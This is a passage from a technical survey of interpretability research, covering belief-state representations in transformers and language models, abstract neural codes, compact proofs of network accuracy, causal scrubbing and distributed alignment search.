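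Mess3 can't be used to test whether a network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol, because in Mess3 the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief state. A second process, which can test this, emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be perfect), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions it didn't need to predict the next symbol.

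This geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers, so an interpreter who looked at one layer at a time would have missed it. The linear form isn't inevitable, since someone had built a transformer by hand that solves the same task perfectly without it. The experiments showed that the belief states were present, but Shai and colleagues hadn't tested whether the network used them and hadn't found a mechanism that updates them. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), interprets attention as the part of that mechanism that moves information around in the space of beliefs.

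### Belief states in language models

These networks were tiny and were trained on data from only one process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six pretrained language models strings of letters like "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The researchers designed 30 of these processes for the study, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. Each string had 20,000 letters, and the language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 before levelling off.

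Linear probes could then read the belief state from the activations, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed. Targeted edits to the part of the state that the probes identified left the predictions about as accurate as before, while substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This partly answers the open question of whether models use these representations.

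The models' own predictions were less impressive. One of the larger models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically did about as well as an ideal observer who remembers only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also trained separate readouts to predict the next letter from each layer, and these predicted better than the model's final output for most combinations of model and process. The activations therefore hold information that the model doesn't fully use in its output, and describing the belief state as "what the model predicts with" would overestimate how well the model uses it.

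The activations also contain more than the correct belief state. For the same string of letters, the researchers worked out the beliefs an observer would hold after assuming a slightly different process. Using a probe, they could recover these mistaken beliefs from the activations more accurately than any linear calculation from the correct beliefs could. The activations evidently still held some information about the past that a perfect predictor of the actual process could discard.

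*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text closer to ordinary writing. Researchers steered a teacher model so that its writing moved between eight hidden states arranged in a ring, then trained a student model on the text. A linear map could recover the probabilities of the eight states from the student's activations, though the result was a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs. However, the R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen the eight states equally often but had not learned how one constrains the next. Most of the score apparently came from recognising the current state from the recent text, and much less came from tracking the process as a whole.

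### A variable that works in new conditions

A probe that works under the conditions it was trained on may rely on a different pattern for each condition rather than on one reusable variable. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues tested for this in monkeys in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020).

The monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink. After every 50 to 70 trials, the right action and the reward for all four images changed without warning. There were two sets of rules, which the researchers call contexts, so a single bit was enough to specify which rules applied. The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong. They then did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen since the switch, so they must have inferred the new context instead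 of relearning each image.

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. Each division is a yes-or-no variable, and context is one of them. To test a variable, the researchers trained a linear decoder on some of the conditions and tested it on the others. For example, they might train it to recognise the context on rewarded trials and test it on unrewarded ones. If this cross-condition generalisation succeeds, they say the variable is in an abstract format.

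A system can pass this test without erasing other distinctions. Let c be +1 or −1 for the two contexts and v be +1 or −1 for reward or no reward, and suppose that three neurons have the activities

(c, v, h·c·v)

relative to their averages. If h is zero, the four conditions form a square. A linear decoder can read c and v, but it can't read whether c and v are equal, because a straight line can't separate opposite corners of a square from the other two. If h is above zero, the third neuron provides that information.

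A decoder trained to recognise context using only rewarded trials gives the three neurons weights proportional to (1, 0, h). On unrewarded trials, its output is 1 − h² for one context and −(1 − h²) for the other, so the sign is correct whenever h is less than 1. At h = 0.5, the decoder generalises perfectly to unrewarded trials if there is no noise, even though every way of dividing the four conditions into two pairs can still be decoded. At h = 1, the four points form a regular tetrahedron and the output on unrewarded trials is zero. A decoder trained on all four conditions can still identify context perfectly, but one trained only on rewarded trials performs at chance on unrewarded ones.

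Bernardi and colleagues recorded from 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex, and found populations that combined these properties. Just before each image appeared, all three areas held both the context and the previous trial's reward in an abstract format. Decoders could also read most of the other divisions. Their accuracy averaged between 70 and 75 percent across all 35 divisions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This accuracy was significantly higher than a perfectly rectangular arrangement, like the square, would have allowed.

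Ordinary decoding alone would have been misleading. The previous action could be decoded from the hippocampus but was not abstract there. After the image appeared, a decoder could identify the context from one prefrontal area with about 90 percent accuracy, but it did no better than chance on new conditions. Someone who relied only on the 90 percent figure would have concluded that the area still held a general "context" variable.

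The geometry also seemed to matter for behaviour. On trials the monkeys got wrong, cross-condition accuracy for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 5 to 7 points, but its margin of error was much larger and the drop wasn't statistically significant. The data therefore don't clearly show that only the abstract format degrades on these trials.

Bernardi and colleagues found the same combination in a small artificial network. They trained it on images of the digits 1 to 8 to report whether the digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to split the eight digits into two equal groups. In the network's last hidden layer, only the two trained splits generalised across conditions, but a decoder could read all 35, with an average accuracy of 96 percent. An interpreter who finds that a layer still distinguishes 1 from 3 can't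 conclude that it has no general variable for "odd", because the layer can keep that detail in directions that barely affect the variable.

### When training produces an abstract format

High accuracy on a task doesn't guarantee this arrangement, since a network's output can be correct with either a square or a tetrahedron. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, work out conditions that guarantee it. They measure the arrangement with a parallelism score. Changing one label moves the activations in some direction, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the directions for two different settings of the other labels. In the three-neuron example, the score is (1 − h²)/(1 + h²), which is 1 for the square, 0.6 at h = 0.5 and 0 for the tetrahedron.

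Wang and colleagues' main theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer that outputs several yes-or-no labels for each input. Training minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on large weights, and every combination of labels is equally common. If the hidden layer has at least two neurons per label, every solution with the lowest possible total of error and penalty has a parallelism score of exactly 1. This guarantee holds only if the inputs are unrelated to one another or resemble each other at least as much in ways that match the labels as in ways that don't. Wang and colleagues also extend the result to other kinds of neurons and to deeper networks.

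At such a solution, the overlap (dot product) between two hidden states is proportional to the number of labels that the inputs share. In the digit task, a 1 and a 7 share one label, and a 1 and an 8 share none. A 1 and a 3 share both labels and have identical hidden states, so no decoder could tell them apart. Giving them different hidden states wouldn't reduce the network's error and would increase the penalty on its weights.

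In this theory the network erases the detail, whereas the trained digit network kept nearly all of it. This is probably because the theorem describes the best possible solution, while ordinary training can stop with small traces of the input still in the activations, which a decoder can pick up if there is little noise. The digit images also may not meet the theorem's assumptions. A brain area has more reason to keep detail that a laboratory task doesn't need, because it has to serve many other tasks.

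In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained networks on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 cities, where the right summary of a city is its coordinates rather than a yes-or-no answer. Networks trained on several tasks developed similar internal maps even when they had no tasks in common. This supports the idea that networks converge on shared variables, although all of them learned about the same simple world. Some tasks made it much harder to add new cities to the map later.

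### Simple answers by design

Researchers chose all these tasks because the right summary for each is simple enough to calculate. A short program can work out an Othello position from a list of moves, the monkeys needed one bit for the context, and Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states. Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the language models could predict well, so their results don't show how often belief states appear when a model predicts badly.

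The same methods can't simply be scaled up, because a belief state needs about as many numbers as there are hidden states. Othello's 64 tiles, with three possible values each, allow up to 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, arrangements, while Othello-GPT's internal state has 512 numbers at each position in the sequence. Those numbers are enough because the network can represent the board tile by tile, and researchers could find that representation because they already knew about the tiles. Shai and colleagues expect that networks trained on natural language must also compress their belief states, but they leave open which information would survive, and no one has a comparable list of variables to look for in ordinary text.

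## Whether simplified models hold on new inputs, and what can be proved

When researchers don't know in advance which variables a network should contain, they usually fit a summary to its internal states on a sample of inputs. They can then test the summary on unfamiliar inputs or try to prove that it holds beyond the sample.

### A bracket-matching network in four dimensions

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match brackets. In a correct sentence, such as "([]{})", each closing bracket matches the most recent open bracket. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. The training set had 200,000 sentences with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of ten. The networks had two layers and an internal state of 32 numbers at each position. The first layer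 seems to compute the depth, and the second uses it to find the bracket that needs closing.

The second layer finds that bracket by comparing a vector for the current position with a vector for each earlier position. To simplify these vectors, Friedman and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They fitted it on 1,000 training sentences, kept only the first few directions, and ran the network without the rest. In another version, they sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.

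With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network matched nearly 100 percent of the original's predictions on new sentences with a familiar pattern of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The test sentences with familiar patterns were also shorter, but the match was still worse on a separate set of short sentences with unfamiliar patterns. On sentences with deeper nesting than in training, the original got about 75 percent right. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network got some cases wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

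When the simplified network attended to the wrong bracket, it was usually off by an even number of positions. In a matching pair, one bracket is always at an odd position and the other at an even one, and one of the strongest patterns in the vectors is whether the depth is odd or even. The errors suggest that the simplification kept this odd-or-even distinction but lost some of the finer information about depth.

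Someone who studied only the simplified network would underestimate how well the original generalises. A different simplification would lead them to overestimate it. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer put all its attention on the single best match instead of spreading it over several positions, a change that doesn't depend on any sample of data. This simplified network matched the original on everything except the deepest sentences, where it did slightly better.

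The researchers then ran similar tests on four-layer networks trained to predict the next character in Java functions. They reduced the vectors in one attention head at a time from 64 dimensions to a smaller number, such as 16. The simplified networks matched the originals' predictions less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that repeated a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on those predictions to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. On another task, turning instructions like "turn thrice" into commands, there was a small gap for longer sequences and none for a new verb.

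Fitting the summary to more varied data might help, but SVD ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, and a direction with little variation may still be essential for some inputs. Friedman and colleagues compare this problem to research on the retina. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experimenters who showed the eye simple bars and grids could not have discovered what these neurons do.

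### Turning an explanation into a proof

A test covers only the inputs someone tries. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead use an interpretation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all its inputs. They write a program that computes a number from a network's weights, and they prove that, for any network with that architecture, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The proof for a particular network consists of this general argument plus a record of the program's run. The record is by far the longer part, so they measure the proof's length by how much computation the program does.

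A program that always outputs zero gives a valid but useless lower bound on a network's accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. An interpretation is useful here if it leads to a bound close to the true accuracy with far less computation than running every input.

Gross and colleagues tried this on transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. They trained 151 of these networks, each with one layer and one attention head, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent.

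The networks' attention head attends more to larger numbers, and increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, so each number's score depends on its share of the attention. On the input 20, 23, 5, 22, the number 23 gets about 76 percent of the attention, 22 gets 22 percent and 20 gets 2 percent, so the network outputs 23.

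If the networks followed this mechanism exactly, one short calculation would prove that they are always right. The hardest case for 23 is when the other three numbers are all 22. The 23 gets 53 percent of the attention and the three 22s together get 47 percent, so the output is still 23. The same calculation works for any largest number, because the factor of 3.4 is the same for all of them.

The real networks only approximate this. They don't reliably copy numbers below about 7, although all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000. A number's position and a direct path that bypasses the attention head also slightly affect the output. The proof has to show that these deviations don't change the answer.

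One proof reduces the problem to inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention averages the contributions of the numbers, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the most harmful of them alone. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network is right on all the simplified inputs built from an input's own numbers, it is right on that input too. The program therefore has to check on the order of 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴ inputs, and it assumes the worst possible order for each.

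Shorter proofs avoid checking every triple by grouping all sufficiently small values of the third number and assuming the most harmful one. Some also replace the matrix that determines attention with its strongest component, which is about 620 times as large as the next.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
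| Checking triples | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Checking pairs | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |
| Checking pairs, with simplified attention | 67.5% | 2²² (4 million) | 2¹² |

The proof that checks triples takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last column gives the number of values someone would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, after accepting the structure the proof assumes. For brute force this number is 64⁵, one score for each of the 64 possible answers on every input.

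The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was usually tighter for networks whose attention matrix was closer to a single component, so tightness seems to reflect how well the interpretation fits. In the clearest case, this fit accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bounds.

### The cost of assuming the worst

A proof has to cover the worst possible value of whatever the interpretation leaves out. Suppose a network's output contains 10,000 small errors, each of which is 0.01 or −0.01 at random. They mostly cancel, so their total is typically about 1 in size. But if we know only that each error is no larger than 0.01, we have to allow for a total of 100. To prove a much tighter bound, we also need to know why the errors don't all have the same sign.

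Considering parts of a network separately can similarly loosen a bound. If one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from −10 to 10, the total is always zero. But the worst case for each part on its own is −10, which gives a lower bound of −20. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one part to the other before taking the worst case of each. Without this step, the 70.2 percent guarantee in the table drops to 34.9 percent.

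The researchers tried to shorten the proof further. The attention matrix is the product of four smaller matrices, and replacing the product with its strongest component causes only a small error. To avoid multiplying the matrices, they approximated each one separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed a useful level of accuracy. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

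Deeper networks make this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how researchers could in principle build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. If εₗ is the error bound at layer l, then

εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δₗ bounds the new error that the layer's explanation introduces. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of δ, the bound after ten layers is 1,023δ, even if the real error stays close to δ.

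Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. The estimates would probably be much more realistic for large networks, but they would not guarantee anything.

### Neurons that add up areas

Researchers knew what went into the layer of neurons in the modular-addition network from earlier sections and what came out, but they hadn't explained what the neurons did in between. They could check their description of the layer only by running the inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains what the neurons do in a version of the network that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 59.

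Each of the 512 neurons mainly handles one of a few frequencies k. The neurons for one frequency together approximate the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron supplies the area of one rectangle under the curve, as in a school exercise on estimating an integral. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, which is how the network identifies it.

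Yip and colleagues can bound the approximation error from the positions and widths of the rectangles, without running the network on any of the 59² = 3,481 inputs. In the network they studied most closely, the bound was 48 to 70 percent of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was only 3 to 5 percent. The bound is loose because it assumes the curve is as steep as possible everywhere, and because the researchers found no quick way to account for errors that partly cancel between neighbouring rectangles. They trained 151 networks. Where the explanation fitted well, the median bound was 40 percent, compared with 85 percent for a naive bound.

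For most neurons, the main frequency accounts for more than 96 percent of the variation in the neuron's input, but they also found that the rest matters. The formula based on the main frequencies matched the network's scores less well (R² = 0.86) than a formula from earlier work on a different algorithm (R² = 0.98). The difference came mostly from a weaker second frequency, twice the main one. For some pairs of numbers, the main frequency hardly separates the right answer from the wrong ones, and those are exactly the pairs where the second frequency supports the right answer. Someone who dropped the second frequency as noise would have underestimated how well the network does on those inputs.

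### Two explanations of the same networks

Compact proofs can also help compare rival explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. One argued that each neuron divides the rearrangements into sets called cosets and responds the same way to every member of a set. Wu and colleagues found further structure in the weights that fits both teams' observations.

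Researchers can turn an explanation into a proof by building an idealised network that follows it exactly. They calculate the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network, then bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right. A mistaken explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because a program calculates the bound from the real network's weights.

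Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them, and the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. They could guarantee nothing for about half of the networks. They found that many of these did differ from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. With the coset explanation, they could guarantee nothing for any network.

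The paper that proposed the coset explanation tested it with causal interventions, and the results seemed consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the coset explanation can't be true, and the results again seemed consistent with it. The interventions therefore couldn't distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

A lower bound of zero on accuracy doesn't refute an explanation, because people have to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions for the coset explanation, which describes the neurons partly correctly. A tight bound is much better evidence, since it is hard to prove one with little computation without knowing something true about the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly recommends compact proofs because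 they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, whatever method produced it.

### Proving that pixels don't matter

Other researchers prove which parts of an input a network's answer depends on. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) look for a set of pixels in an image that, when held fixed, guarantees the network's classification won't change however the other pixels vary within a given range. The set is minimal if freeing any one of its pixels would break this guarantee.

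An explanation depends on how far the input may change as well as on the input itself. Suppose the network that finds the largest of four numbers receives 20, 23, 5 and 22, and each number may change by at most one. Fixing 23 is enough to guarantee the answer, because none of the others can exceed it. If the numbers may change by two, 22 could become 24, so we have to fix 22 as well.

Two pixels can each be harmless alone but change the answer together, so testing them one at a time isn't enough. For every wrong class, FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could help that class. It frees a batch of pixels if their combined help can't overcome the right class's lead. It then recalculates the limits for the remaining pixels, which often lets it free more. These limits are approximate, so FAME may keep some pixels fixed unnecessarily. A slower, exact solver can free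 them if the network is small enough.

On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, FAME combined with an exact solver fixed an average of 114 pixels for a small convolutional network and took 34 seconds per image. An earlier method, VERIX+, fixed 160 and took 57 seconds. For one network that classifies traffic signs, FAME fixed more features than VERIX+ (333 versus 313) but was about six times faster.

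Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on networks that are tiny by current standards, though they describe it as scaling to large ones. One of the digit classifiers has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The largest network has five convolutional and two linear layers and classifies photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's first pass freed only about 5 pixels per photograph, and repeated passes freed 476 but took 32 minutes. They report a lower average of 241 for the complete procedure and don't explain the difference.

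This kind of guarantee is about the input and doesn't show how the network reaches its answer. A network that finds the largest number by looking up the input in an enormous table would have the same explanation for 20, 23, 5, 22 as one that attends to large numbers. A claim about the internal state can distinguish these networks, but proving it requires bounding the effect of everything the claim leaves out.

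### How far tests and proofs reach

Generalisation tests are an easy way to refute a summary. Friedman and colleagues only had to run two networks on the same new sentences and count disagreements, and other researchers can do this with much larger models. But the result depends heavily on how well the experimenter chooses the new inputs.

A proof covers every input in a stated set, but someone has to specify both the set and what counts as a correct answer. That is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, and much harder for a language model that gives medical advice. Even with both specified, a guarantee of 95 percent accuracy allows errors on up to one input in 20, which could include the dangerous ones. It would make sense to test a summary first and attempt a proof only for narrow claims that pass.

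The compact proofs described here all concern networks with one layer of attention or one layer of neurons. Gross and colleagues used inputs of four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could run the brute-force proof as a comparison. They couldn't find a much shorter proof for the part of the network that copies numbers, and they learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs about how the networks work.

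Researchers are now trying to prove narrower claims about larger models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks guarantees for circuits that a program discovers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a mechanism observed on one input, such as an attention head that detects repeated words, and tries to prove that it persists under every small change to that input. Passing error bounds from layer to layer became unmanageable after a single layer, so the method makes one linear approximation of the whole stack of layers around the chosen input. The paper reports that this works for pretrained transformers. The proof covers only inputs within a limited distance of the chosen one, so it can't show that the head does the same thing on an unrelated prompt.

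## Tests that swap internal states in trained networks

If a summary leaves out only irrelevant detail, any two internal states with the same summary value are interchangeable, as the states for (7, 1) and (4, 4) were in the stepwise adding network. Researchers can test this in a trained network by swapping such states and checking whether the network's behaviour stays the same. Unlike a compact proof, this test doesn't need a bound on the effect of everything the summary leaves out, so researchers can run it on any network whose activations they can edit.

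### Swapping everything at once

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns the idea into an algorithm. The researcher supplies a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of the proposed explanation, and a list of which parts correspond. If the explanation is correct, any part of the network with no counterpart in it should be irrelevant.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is above 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the two results. D also receives the output of component C, which supposedly doesn't matter. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

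1. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes.
2. For D, choose a random input with the same answer, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. For A, choose an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on whether the first number is above 3, such as (2, 7, 8). For B, choose one that agrees on the second number, such as (6, 4, 0). For C, choose any input at all.
4. Give A the number 2 from its chosen input and B the number 4 from its own. Fill in the numbers that each of them supposedly ignores from further random inputs.
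5. Run the network on this patchwork and compare its output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

None of the original numbers remain, but if the hypothesis is correct, the network should still answer yes. The researcher repeats the swap with many reference inputs and compares the network's average performance with and without it.

This procedure tests only how each variable groups the inputs. The hypothesis doesn't have to specify how A's activation encodes "above 3", and a different variable that grouped the inputs the same way would get the same score.

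Researchers often test whether a component matters by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research argues that this tests something else. For instance, a component's output may always be close to 5, and later layers may work properly only if it is. Setting the output to zero would then break the network, although the component carries almost no information about the input. Replacing the output with its value on another input would keep the network working, because that value would also be close to 5.

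### Brackets and repeated names

The first test case was a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers had a hypothesis with three claims:

- Two attention heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero.
- The first two heads get their information from one position, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening brackets.
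- The third head checks the depth separately at every position, reading from right to left.

The researchers measured performance by the network's loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. They set 100 percent at the original network's loss and 0 percent at the loss after randomly shuffling the right answers. Testing the first two claims together recovered 88 percent of the performance, testing the first and third recovered 84 percent, and testing all three recovered 72 percent. The test of all three combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

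These percentages are high partly because they are measured against a very high loss. The network is nearly always right and very confident, so shuffling the answers produces many confident mistakes and a loss of 4.30. Only 26 percent of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26 percent probability of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. That is 87 percent on this scale, well above the score of the full hypothesis. The swapped network may still distinguish balanced from unbalanced strings better than that model does, because its loss also includes a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. But "72 percent recovered" doesn't mean that the researchers explained 72 percent of what the network does.

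The second test case concerned induction heads, which help a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "ley" the next time "urs" appears. In the standard account, an earlier attention head marks each token with the token before it. The induction head then attends to the position marked "urs", which holds "ley", and copies that token.

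An attention head matches a query from the current position against keys from earlier positions, and the match determines how much of each position's value the head copies. In the standard account of induction heads, the query and value depend only on the tokens at their own positions, and the key depends only on the output of an earlier head. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a two-layer model, using texts that end in tokens after which induction often helps predict the next token. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other texts raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table shows how much of that difference each hypothesis recovered.

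| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also allow the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let the query and key depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave several first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as looking only at the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

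Testing the parts of the standard account separately would have made it look much better than its combined score of 35 percent. The refinements add details it missed. For example, the heads apparently use several recent tokens to detect whether two passages match.

The researchers preferred the final hypothesis to the one that scored 91 percent because it is more specific about what the first-layer heads do. A hypothesis that allows no swaps would score 100 percent but explain nothing, so the score is useful mainly for comparing hypotheses that are about equally specific.

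### Errors that cancel

A more specific hypothesis can score higher than a less specific one, even though it permits more swaps. In the bracket network, one hypothesis about the head that checks the depth recovered 77 percent of the performance. The researchers then divided the head's input at each position into four terms and took each term from a different string. This allowed more mixing, but the score rose to 84 percent.

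The head apparently detected signs of imbalance that the hypothesis left out. When a whole input came from another string, those signs often made the network wrongly answer "unbalanced". Mixing terms from several strings weakened some of those signs, so one departure from the network's real mechanism partly hid another.

Redwood Research explains how this can happen in general. Suppose two components add the same random error to the output, typically about 1 in size, so that their combined error is about 2. If the experimenter takes the two components' activations from different inputs, the errors are independent and partly cancel, and the total is typically about 1.4. The swaps therefore reduce this error, which can offset damage they do elsewhere.

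A hypothesis can also score too well by omitting a circuit that lowers the network's performance. A network may use a shortcut that works on most inputs and a second circuit that suppresses the shortcut when it would fail. On inputs where the shortcut works, suppressing it only hurts performance. If the hypothesis omits the second circuit, the shortcut appears to explain more of the performance than it does, and the researcher may stop looking for other components that contribute.

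The proposed remedy lets an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. For the bracket network, the adversary could require all four terms to come from the same string, which the hypothesis also permits, and the score would fall back to 77 percent. The remedy works only if the adversary thinks of the right restriction.

Other limits come from the data. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the algorithm can't determine which one a component detects. It also swaps activations only between inputs that agree exactly on a variable, which is awkward for continuous quantities. A hypothesis can also be so specific that there is no second matching input to swap with. For example, there is probably only one text on the web with one particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and one particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234.

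Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, wrote in a comment on the Redwood Research post that the work's main contribution was a set of negative results that led the team to abandon interpretability. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models. He recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks, such as detecting tampering with a measurement. Another commenter replied that tests of this kind had been fairly successful on very small networks, and that explanations of modular addition held up quite well. The two views are compatible, and the induction results fit both, since the explanation improved greatly but became much less simple.

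### Learning where a variable is stored

In causal scrubbing, the researcher has to say which part of the network holds each variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a way to search for that part. DAS uses interchange interventions between inputs with different values of the variable, so the high-level model predicts a specific new output instead of no change.

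The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy. DAS then learns a rotation of the layer's activations. At each training step, it rotates the states for two inputs, copies that many dimensions from one to the other, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to the high-level model's prediction, while the network's weights stay fixed.

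In the earlier example, where two neurons mixed S with c, the experimenter knew in advance how to separate the variables. DAS has to find the separation from the results of its swaps.

Geiger and colleagues used DAS to find the rotation for the pairs task described earlier. In a layer of 16 neurons, the best rotation reached an IIA of 100 percent for the algorithm that compares each pair first, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 60 percent. The 100 percent was measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation, so it shows how well a rotation can fit those swaps. We would need new swaps to test how well this rotation generalises.

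They also fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply that they are not playing instruments. The proposed algorithm had two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second, and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS again reached 100 percent on its training swaps.

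This perfect score was misleading about what the network stored. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation within the part of the state that seemed to hold the implication. This isolated a part that behaved as the identity of the first word, with up to 98 percent accuracy. The network had stored the two words rather than a yes-or-no answer about them. The original swaps succeeded because copying both "taxi" and "car" also copies the fact that one implies the other. The same decomposition scored about 51 percent on the pairs task, close to chance, so that network did seem to have reduced each pair to "same" or "different".

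Successful swaps don't show that the network has already erased the detail the summary leaves out. The network may still hold it, just as the earlier network kept a, b and c separate until its last layer, and it might matter for another task.

As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the pairs task. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance. But when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, IIA rose, because a rotation could pick out useful structure from many random mechanisms. They took the experiment as evidence that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour. It also suggests that researchers should be more careful with large networks, as do Sutter and colleagues' results with flexible maps.

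Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2023) then applied a variant called boundless DAS to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Boundless DAS also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. Alpaca's task was to determine whether a price lay between two limits. The researchers found that its internal states matched an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit, and that the match held when the inputs and instructions changed. Alpaca was much larger than the networks in earlier tests, but people could still easily list the plausible algorithms for the task.

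### A route the network doesn't normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that swapping a subspace can produce the predicted output through a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

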